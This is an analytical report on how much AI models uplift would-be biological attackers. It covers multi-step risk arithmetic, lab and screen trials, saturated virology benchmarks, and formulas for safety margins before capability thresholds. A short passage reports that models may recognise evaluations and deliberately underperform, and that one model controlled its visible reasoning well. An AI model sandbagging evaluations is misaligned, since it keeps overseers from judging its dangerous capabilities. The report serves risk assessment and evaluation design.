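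Judging a model's risk relative to competitors' models creates a further problem. In October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of relative risk. OpenAI, for example, said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Williams and colleagues reply that attackers may not know about the rival's model, may find it hard to switch, or may do better with both models than with either alone. The two models that together multiply the chance by sixteen are an example of the last possibility.

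Developers need to compare a new model with both a current baseline and a fixed one. By comparing it with today's tools, they can estimate what withholding the model would achieve. By comparing it with the tools of a fixed year, they can estimate how far all the models together have moved towards the danger threshold. If the second figure is too high, somebody has to act, even though it may be wrong to blame the latest developer, whose model added only 20 per cent. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to bring the total down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

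Keeping a baseline fixed is harder than choosing a baseline year. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) points out that uncertain biological data, differences between places and the role of tacit knowledge make it difficult to set a credible baseline and track change against it. Evaluators could reduce the problem by repeating the same tasks under the same conditions with each new generation of models and with a group that has only the older tools.

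### What the arithmetic cannot show

The multiplied-steps model shows that partial help could add up to a large effect, but it gives no evidence that it has. The size of the effect also depends partly on how the analyst divides the work. If each of the five steps is split into two equally difficult ones, the starting chance of success is still 1 in 3,125. But an AI model that raises the chance of success at each of the ten steps by half multiplies the overall chance by 58, compared with 7.6 for the same improvement to five steps. The attack is the same in both cases, but assuming an equal gain at every step is a stronger assumption when there are more steps.

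Nobody can check the estimates against real attacks either. Anterola and colleagues note that cybersecurity analysts can correct a bad estimate using records of actual breaches. Biology has no comparable record, so the numbers come from expert judgement. The procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with an attacker's success rate at a step without AI. The estimator then imagines a language model that can barely complete a given benchmark task, sets the lowest and highest plausible success rates for an attacker who has it, and chooses a figure within that range. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the figure is still a guess.

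Righetti's estimate of about 1 per cent a year has a wide 90 per cent range, from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, but some individuals gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have biased them towards it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) raises the possibility of the same bias in its own expert reviews. It also acknowledges that treating each step as either a success or a failure misses partial successes that make a later step harder.

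Researchers could get better evidence by testing people on harmless stand-in tasks for each step, with and without AI, against a baseline that stays the same from year to year. Some participants would need to attempt the whole sequence to show how far skill carries over. Anterola and colleagues know of no published exercise in biology that covers the whole sequence, estimates each step, uses an explicit baseline and is accepted across companies. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing a whole sequence, but such a finding can't rule out small gains at many steps.

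If such measurements existed, Anterola and colleagues would use them to set a common minimum threshold. A computer would combine the estimates for all the steps many thousands of times, drawing each from its range of uncertainty. The threshold would apply if the overall uplift at the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a figure fixed in advance. If that figure were a doubling, a 10% probability that the model had doubled an attacker's chance of success would be enough. The researchers would count only gains at the steps that still hold attackers back. This restriction needs care because doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance. It is reasonable where a step has almost no room left to improve, or where another step keeps the overall chance negligible.

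The sceptics would have a strong case if novices' chance of success at one step stayed near zero through several generations of models and nobody found a way around that step. Steady gains at every step, including the hardest, would be strong evidence against the sceptics, even if no novice had yet completed the whole sequence.

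## What controlled trials show about the expertise AI replaces

Much of the evidence on whether AI helps beginners at the laboratory bench comes from one experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless laboratory tasks, and let half of them use AI. Other researchers have tested participants only on computer tasks, where AI appears far more helpful. A few trials have recruited trained biologists, but only to plan work, not to carry it out.

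### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant bench work. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 sessions of four hours each, and the only other instruction they received was in safety. The AI group could use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI then offered, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

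Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the number of people who finished all three. Four people with AI and five people without it did so.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet alone | Ratio (95% interval or P value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| The same, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
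| A typical single task, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| The single task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The P value for the main result was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would still occur about three times in four. The trial therefore showed no sign that AI helped people finish. But it is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because so few people finished and the number who did differed by one between the two groups.

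The researchers designed the trial expecting 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Far fewer finished, and at the actual rates, Hong and colleagues calculate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that AI had doubled a success rate of 6.6 per cent.

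After the trial ended, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model lets the effect of AI differ between tasks but uses data from all of them to estimate each effect, so data from a task that many people finished help to estimate the effect on a task that few did. It also accounts for differences in people's laboratory skill. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

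If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies in that interval. At the low end, people with AI succeed about a quarter less often than people without it, and at the high end they succeed more than two and a half times as often. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside the interval, and so is a doubling. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5 per cent, which is suggestive but lower than scientists usually require.

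Hong and colleagues emphasise the top of the interval because it makes an average uplift above 2.6 times unlikely. This is useful because some people had feared a much larger uplift. But the interval is wide enough that people who want proof of uplift and people who want proof of safety could reach opposite decisions about the same models.

The same model that gives the 1.42 ratio puts the ratio for finishing all three core tasks at only 1.32. Multiplying 1.42 across three barriers would give almost 2.9, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the gain at each one. One possible reason is that the same capable people tend to finish everything, with or without AI. But there were only nine finishers, so the 1.32 estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

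The better signs for AI are in the partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group got through 21 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent. A more careful analysis gave probabilities of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. On the task with the clearest difference, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. (The significant result for that task in the last row of the table deserves some caution. It leaves out people who missed sessions, which partly undoes the random draw, and it is one of many comparisons.)

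The trial was in some ways easier than working alone, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. It may also have understated what AI could do, because participants could work only during sessions and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. However, heavier users did no better than light users on the one task with enough successes to check. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them.

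### Bad advice or unskilled hands

For one task, the trial's low success rates are weaker evidence than they first seemed that practical skill is the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Part of the task was planning that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having planned correctly, of whom only 12 finished, a success rate of 21 per cent for the hands-on part. According to the notebooks, only 29 had started the lab work with a plan that could have worked, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent.

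Hands-on work may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it seemed, and wrong advice from the models more of one. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people with bad plans might have failed anyway. The 29 may also have been the most able members of the group, in which case 41 per cent is too high for everyone else. Newer models avoid several of the old mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so the reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from them, but it doesn't measure that uplift because no beginner in this study tried their advice in a lab.

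Earlier bench trials were too small to help much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, some with ChatGPT and some without. The results leaned in AI's favour but were not statistically significant. In a trial with five people in each group, the AI group needs at least four more successes than the other group to pass the usual test of significance. A pilot of this size can show whether a testing method works, but it is too small to distinguish a modest uplift from none.

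### Novices at a screen

Researchers had begun with planning exercises, which need no laboratory. In 2024 RAND had 36 people with varying expertise draw up plans for a hypothetical attack. One of the two models it tested slightly raised their scores and the other slightly lowered them, but neither difference was significant. The same year, OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These differences were not significant either, and the models in both studies are now very old.

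The results changed with the 2025 models. Anthropic ran trials in which novices drew up plans with Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4, and it saw notable uplift. This was one of its reasons for applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, which it did without waiting for anyone to succeed in a laboratory.

The largest recent screen-based study is by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, using AI for some questions and only the internet for others. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the long computing tasks, each either with or without AI. Participants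 with AI could use several leading models and check one against another.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for a ratio of odds, and the odds of a right answer are

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

where *p* is the proportion of answers that are right. AI raised that proportion from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This multiplies the odds by about four, but the accuracy itself by about three and a half. Either way the effect is large and clearly not due to chance. It also means that novices with AI still got more than four answers in five wrong.

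On three of the four sets of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The novices scored 41 per cent against the experts' 31 on a test about human pathogens, for example, and 28 per cent against 22 on one about virology. The experts did better on molecular biology, with 33 per cent against 25. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and these were questions that most experts got wrong, so the study doesn't show that a novice with AI could do an expert's job.

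The results suggest that much of the expertise was in the models and that novices used it badly. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 per cent, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult models. If people learn to ask better questions and trust good answers, uplift could rise without any new model. On one very hard general test, however, novices with AI beat every model working alone. Some participants had found questions from that test posted in full online, so search engines may partly explain the result.

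AI made no clear difference on one set of long virology problems, where novices scored 53 per cent with it and 58 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, a good part of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding and explaining the right source. (That set had other troubles. The researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the version for human participants, and some models refused to answer.)

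### Why the screen and the bench disagree

The choice of models cannot explain much of the gap between the two studies, because both used the mid-2025 generation of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models.

Part of the gap arises because a high success rate has less room to multiply. A rate of 5 per cent can double several times, but 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded at the bench task with the clearest difference, so the ratio of success rates for that task could not have exceeded 1.8. Odds allow a fairer comparison because they have no such limit. The gap is smaller when measured this way, but AI still multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.8 on that task, compared with 4.16 on screen.

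Beginners at the bench also need skills that test questions don't require. An expert has written each question, using the right terms and including the relevant facts. At the bench, beginners have to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which facts are relevant and describe them to the model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that laboratory work is full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which existing tests may miss. Hong and colleagues add that a beginner often can't think of the question that would expose a wrong answer.

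Mistakes also matter more at the bench than on a test. Someone who makes the right choice nine times in ten would score about 90 per cent on a test, but would complete an experiment that depends on ten correct choices only 35 per cent of the time. Overconfidence makes this worse. When novices with AI in the Scale AI study said they were 100 per cent sure, they averaged about 45 per cent. That was better than the 35 per cent of equally confident novices without AI, but someone so sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it before spending a week on an experiment.

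Some skills are easier to show than to describe, which may be why participants in the Active Site trial liked YouTube so much. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar limit among working scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report was not a controlled trial, but it suggests that lack of training is only part of the reason AI helps less at the bench.

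The screen studies therefore measure expertise that a model could supply, while the bench trials measure how much of it a particular group of people managed to use. A company that relies on the screen studies will tend to act early, and one that relies on the bench trials will tend to act late, especially if its users are still learning to use the models well.

### Experts with AI

Anthropic has run the main trials with trained biologists, in which people with doctorates planned difficult work either with a model or with the internet alone. Participants using Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the internet group, and those using the later Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Experts using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, scored 0.64 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.37 for the internet group. That trial had 33 participants, and the difference was statistically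 significant.

The last two scores give a ratio of about 1.7, but this doesn't mean that uplift fell between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, because the exercises and scoring were different and the ratio depends heavily on how well the internet group does. In each trial, AI helped people who already knew a lot. This counts against the idea that uplift mainly comes from giving beginners facts that any expert knows.

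Graders judged none of the plans made with Mythos Preview fully viable. Anthropic treats remaining errors of this kind as evidence that a model is short of its upper threshold, CB-2, which is reasonable. But a plan with one serious flaw may be much closer to working than a plan with ten, and a real team could find the flaw by trying the plan out, which participants can't do in a trial that ends with a written document.

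For later models, Anthropic has relied more on expert ratings and team exercises. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 no higher. No expert gave either model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist.

The team exercise for Mythos 5.1 comes closer to testing what expertise a model replaces. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in a relevant field and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams did slightly better on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.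 Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. That may be right, but five teams is a very small sample, and because every team had the model, the exercise doesn't show how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it.

Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Opinions like this are hard to interpret, because Active Site's participants changed their minds about AI as they used it. The experts also noticed that the model offered optimistic plans and readily corrected them when challenged, so people who knew what to challenge caught its errors, while others carried them forward.

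The exercise for version 5.2 was larger and had similar results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes graders who estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model. For Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, the estimate was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of specialists. Nobody actually did the work without the model, so the time estimates are much weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but wants to know what score would have put it over, and doubts that this method would give warning of a sudden jump.

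*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent published tests, in which the model works alone to predict the outcomes of experiments, invent methods of analysis and run a simulated laboratory. These tests show how far the model might get without skilled help, but not how much it adds to what a skilled person can do.

There appears to be no published trial of experts using AI at the bench, which is the evidence that the upper thresholds most need. The skilled teams that CB-2 covers can already do laboratory work and spot many of the errors that made Active Site's novices fail, so a poor result for undergraduates is weak evidence about these teams. But a trial of experts might also find that AI saves them time on written work and doesn't affect whether their experiments work, which would support waiting.

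### How quickly the results age

Active Site's trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Similarly, Opus 4 came out halfway through the Scale AI study, and only 11 per cent of participants used it.

Some of the delay is unavoidable. Researchers have to recruit people, give them weeks at the bench and analyse the results without knowing who had AI. In this field they also have to consider whether publishing could do harm, and Active Site's advisory board had to authorise publication. Companies could test models before release, but trials take a lot of effort. Anthropic may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, on the grounds that the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is sensible for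 one model, but a long run of small improvements could be released without anyone repeating the trial.

If a 2025 model clearly helped people, a better model from 2026 will very probably help them too, but if the 2025 model made no clear difference, the newer one still might. The finding that AI helps novices and experts with on-screen tasks is therefore still good evidence. The finding of no clear benefit in the laboratory needs repeating with a new model before anyone relies on it to leave that model unrestricted. A repeat might still prove the sceptics right, since better advice won't help much if beginners can't carry it out.

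### A trial that would settle more of the dispute

Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be a good start, but a better trial would recruit novices, people with general training in biology, and experienced scientists working outside their speciality. All of them would do harmless stand-in tasks that specialists had checked in advance, and some would take one project from beginning to end.

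It should also have a comparison that the existing trials lack. One group would have the internet alone, another would have the internet and the best current model, and a third would have the internet and a human specialist to consult. With these three groups, researchers could estimate directly how much of the specialist's contribution the model replaces:

$$R = \frac{p_{AI} - p_{net}}{p_{spec} - p_{net}}$$

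Each *p* is the share of a group that succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent succeed with the internet alone, 50 per cent with the model and 60 per cent with the specialist. Then *R* is 0.75, meaning the model raises the success rate three-quarters as much as the specialist does. If the specialist made hardly any difference, the researchers would know that they had chosen the wrong tasks or that people lacked something other than advice.

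This would be expensive, but a trial of experienced scientists might need fewer participants. If half of them succeed without AI, about 93 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 70 per cent with AI. Detecting a doubling among Active Site's novices would take 320, though experts are harder to recruit and cost more.

A laboratory could keep the results current by running the trial continuously, adding a group for each important new model and comparing that group with internet-only participants from the same period. Medical researchers similarly test several drugs against a shared control group. Companies would have to provide models before release, without safety filters, under strict security. An independent body would hold the detailed results and publish only the overall figures.

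Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what results would change their minds. The case for a wide margin would be much weaker if the whole uncertainty interval for the uplift to experienced scientists stayed below an agreed limit through several generations of models. If those scientists instead did about as well with a model as with a specialist, the model would have shown the capability CB-2 describes in a safe setting, and waiting for further proof would be hard to defend.

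## Whether tests can locate the line, and how wide a margin their error requires

A company has to decide about each model before release, long before anyone could run a trial like that. It relies on automated tests, expert ratings and team exercises, and someone then judges whether the results amount to "significant" help. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Mowshowitz calls such decisions "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

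### Tests on which models beat the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of multiple-choice virology questions that include images. Experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable. The first three scores below come from Anterola and colleagues and the rest from Anthropic, which recently updated its version of the test.

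| Model | Released | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 35% | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 41% | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 52% | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | | 58% |

All of these models beat the experts comfortably, so that result no longer helps a company tell which models are over a threshold. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat an expert-level score as necessary but not sufficient for crossing their proposed minimum threshold.

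Scores rose by about two points a month between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. They have hardly moved since, although Anthropic found significant gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 across its chemical and biological tests as a whole. A test is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it can't separate better ones from worse. This test no longer shows differences that Anthropic can detect by other means, even though scores are still about 40 points below its ceiling and Anterola and colleagues counted it as unsaturated in July.

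The update also swapped the order of two models, with Opus 5 losing four points and Mythos 5 gaining three. Anthropic considers the two versions equivalent and does not regard either change as meaningful, which is probably right. But at two points of progress a month, the software change shifted each model's score by the equivalent of one and a half to two months.

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that models have not saturated, that people outside one company have validated, and that covers an attack from beginning to end, but found none. The virology test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of an attack. Models have saturated the long written questions that OpenAI used. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering a whole attack, but no other company runs them and outsiders can't repeat them.

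Cybersecurity testers can build a simulated company network and check whether a model completes an entire 32-step attack on it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six attempts out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. Nobody could ethically build the biological equivalent, so biologists have to infer a model's overall capability from tests of individual steps.

Models also do well on component skills that matter for the upper thresholds. Mythos 5.1 matched the best performers among 57 specialists on a test of designing RNA sequences, an ability Anthropic calls necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. MCNAIR found that Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on failures observed by human testers, who reported weak ideas, poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated technical advice.

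### Errors in both directions

Some scores understate a model's ability because of how testers grade the answers. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos Preview scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, while the more capable Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Mythos 5's answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned points. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5 was worse at the task, but a company that applied the 0.80 threshold mechanically would have wrongly concluded that its ability was below the notable level.

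A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged slightly less helpful to experts than the model before it. The lower result could reflect a real decline, noise in a small trial, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instance of deliberate underperformance, but the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, where testers would look for signs of it.

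To measure a model's full ability, testers use a version without the usual refusals. Even this version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was slight. The company suspected that the test version of Mythos 5.1 showed the model's weaknesses more strongly than the released version did, so it became modestly less confident in its assessment.

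Poor tools can hide ability as well. Anthropic expects better software and prompting to fix several of Mythos 5's faults, including invented citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions. In the exercise for version 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, teams had significant trouble with the products and tools around the model. A determined group with months to work might fix such problems, so a test run with them in place understates what the group could get from the model.

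Anthropic argues that AI performs worse in real work than on tidy, measurable tasks. It has seen this mostly in software engineering but believes it also holds for biological research. It also finds that getting the best results from a model takes scientific skill, experience with AI and repeated attempts. If so, high test scores overstate the danger from ordinary users.

Human ratings are noisy too. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third expert gave it a 0.

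The crop-disease exercise, which gave Anthropic its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might meet CB-2, has also produced unstable results. When six teams used Mythos 5 in June, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. With the slightly stronger Mythos 5.1, the specialists did marginally better. If the rule were that a model crosses CB-2 when generalists using it outperform specialists, Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold but the stronger Mythos 5.1 would not.

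The results also don't form a trend that can be extrapolated. Graders estimated that people without AI would have needed an average of 72.5 working days to match the Mythos 5 teams and 15 to match the version 5.2 teams. The version 5.2 teams came later and had different problems to solve, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the newer model helped less.

### Deciding without a clear answer

Because of this uncertainty, some developers have activated safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help described in the company's lower threshold, so it released the model with the stricter ASL-3 protections. That August, OpenAI said it did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold but treated the model as High.

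Such decisions become almost automatic as tests saturate. If a model fails an easy task that an attacker would need to do, testers have good evidence that it falls short of the threshold. Once it passes every such task, they no longer have that evidence, but they don't have proof of danger either. Anthropic now works this way at the lower threshold, and said it would class a model like Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

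By April 2026 Anthropic doubted that it could apply its own wording. Anterola and colleagues quote its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company wrote that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes CB-1. It added that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons if the CB-2 wording of the time was taken "at face value". Anthropic called this "a very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy addressed, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so in late May, shortly before releasing Mythos 5.

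A company may be right to correct a threshold whose wording covers harmless models, but changing the wording after models have met the threshold also changes the margin for test error.

Even under the new wording, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be "near the border" of CB-2, though short of it, and thought it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. But the model rarely produced original ideas, and it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic considered the resulting catastrophic risk low, though higher than for any previous model.

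Anthropic then acted on both thresholds by giving Fable 5, the public form of the model, the usual CB-1 protections and new filters that restrict advanced biological research. Vetted users could apply for Mythos 5. Anthropic made the same decision about Mythos 5.1, and version 5.2 also stayed below CB-2.

The model counts as over the CB-1 threshold unless someone shows otherwise, but it counts as under the CB-2 threshold while it has weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying. CB-2 describes a whole project, from design to use, so evaluators would need evidence about every part to conclude that the model has crossed it, and one serious weakness anywhere is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Honest evaluators who follow this procedure will therefore tend to declare the crossing late.

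Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the designs Mythos 5 produced would work, so they might be better or worse than they looked. This uncertainty is a reason to leave a wider margin for error, but it is little help in judging whether the model is above or below the threshold.

### How many months a margin needs

If evaluators can estimate how wrong they might be, they can work out how much margin they need. The calculation is easiest in months of AI progress. A threshold ten months short of the danger line is one that models will reach ten months before they become dangerous, if progress continues at its present pace. The margin *m* is then

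$$m = R + z\sigma$$

where *R* is how many months it takes to respond once a model reaches the threshold, and *σ* is the standard error of the estimated distance to the danger line, also in months. The number *z* depends on how small a chance of being late the company will accept.

The inputs throughout this calculation are invented. Suppose a response takes 6 months and the standard error is 3 months. With a margin of 6 months, the safeguards would be ready on the estimated day of danger. But the real day is as likely to come before the estimate as after it, so the company has a 50 per cent chance of being late. Reducing that to 10 per cent requires a *z* of 1.28, which adds 3.8 months and gives a margin of about 10 months. For a 1 per cent chance, *z* is 2.33 and the margin is about 13 months.

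Precautionary activation corresponds to the second term. If the safeguards are ready and the company can switch them on at once, *R* is close to zero. Even then, a company that accepts only a 1 per cent chance of being late should switch them on 7 months before it expects to need them. The formula therefore supports applying extra safeguards to a model "near the border" of CB-2. But Anthropic thinks that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing its parameters. Anthropic is still developing defences against that, so *R* for theft is well above zero.

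### What chance of being late to accept

The tolerated chance doesn't have to be a matter of taste. Write *α* for the chance of being late, *c*<sub>E</sub> for the cost of each month that the safeguards are in place too early, and *c*<sub>L</sub> for the cost of each month that they are late. Now add one month to the margin. With probability 1 − *α* the safeguards would have been on time anyway, and the extra month costs *c*<sub>E</sub>. With probability *α* they would have been late, and the extra month saves *c*<sub>L</sub>. The margin is the right size when the two balance:

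$$(1 - \alpha)\,c_E = \alpha\,c_L \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha = \frac{c_E}{c_E + c_L}$$

Shopkeepers use the same reasoning to decide how many newspapers to order when unsold copies are worthless. With a response time of 6 months, it gives these margins:

| Cost of a late month relative to an early one | Tolerated chance of being late | Margin if error is 1 month | Margin if error is 3 months | Margin if error is 6 months |
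|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 7.3 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| 99 times | 1% | 8.3 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 9.1 | 15.3 | 24.5 |

If both sides agree that being late is much worse than being early, even a large disagreement about how much worse changes the required margin little. With an error of 3 months, treating lateness as 999 times worse instead of 99 times worse adds about 2 months to the margin. Doubling the error to 6 months, with lateness still 99 times worse, adds 7 months.

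The margin changes much more when people dispute whether late safeguards are worse than early ones. Suppose that each unprotected month carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths, and that each month of early safeguards leads to 10 deaths by slowing medical research. The tolerable chance of safeguards arriving late is then about 1 per cent, and the margin is 13 months. A critic who thinks that slowing the research leads to 110 deaths a month would accept a chance of about 10 per cent, which reduces the margin to about 10 months.

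A sceptic might put the monthly chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000, which means 10 expected deaths for each unprotected month. If early safeguards also cause 10 deaths a month, the tolerated chance of being late is 50 per cent and the margin equals the response time. If they cause 110, the tolerated chance rises to 92 per cent and the margin falls to about 2 months. That is less time than the company needs to respond, so it would be choosing to be late. Most of the disagreement between those who want a wide margin and those who want to wait for demonstrated uplift falls within this range of 2 to 13 months, and it comes from different estimates of how likely an attack is and how much harm the restrictions do.

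Companies can reduce the monthly burden of being early by improving their filters. Constantin reported an 85 per cent cut in Fable 5's biology blocks. If the burden fell by the same proportion, which is a generous assumption, a company that had accepted a 10 per cent chance of being late should now accept only 1.6 per cent, and its margin would grow from 9.8 to 12.4 months. By this reasoning, better filters are a reason to switch safeguards on sooner, although people usually treat them as a reason to relax.

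### What the formula leaves out

Companies test models at intervals, and a model can cross a threshold just after a test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are behind the leaders', requires a full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one evaluated. In the worst case, a six-month interval adds six months to the margin, which raises it from about 10 months to about 16 in the 10 per cent example. An interval of ten weeks, the time between the last two versions of Anthropic's top model, would add a little over two months.

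The pace of progress may also change. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a company will still need 6 months to respond, but models will advance in that time as much as they used to in 12. The margin for a 10 per cent chance then rises to nearly 16 months of progress at the old pace, even if the error stays the same. A sudden jump would be worse, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

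A standard error describes mistakes that are as likely to go one way as the other. If tests consistently miss 4 months' worth of ability because the testers lack good tools, the company has to add those 4 months to its margin. If Anthropic is right that models do worse in real laboratories than in tests, the company can subtract something from the margin. Nobody has measured either bias in biology, and they could be large enough to outweigh the difference between a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance.

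The 1 per cent figure is also the less trustworthy of the two, because it depends on how often very large errors occur. The bell curve used to calculate these values of *z* assumes that such errors are rare. Forecasts of new technology have few past cases to check against, so large errors may be more common than the curve implies.

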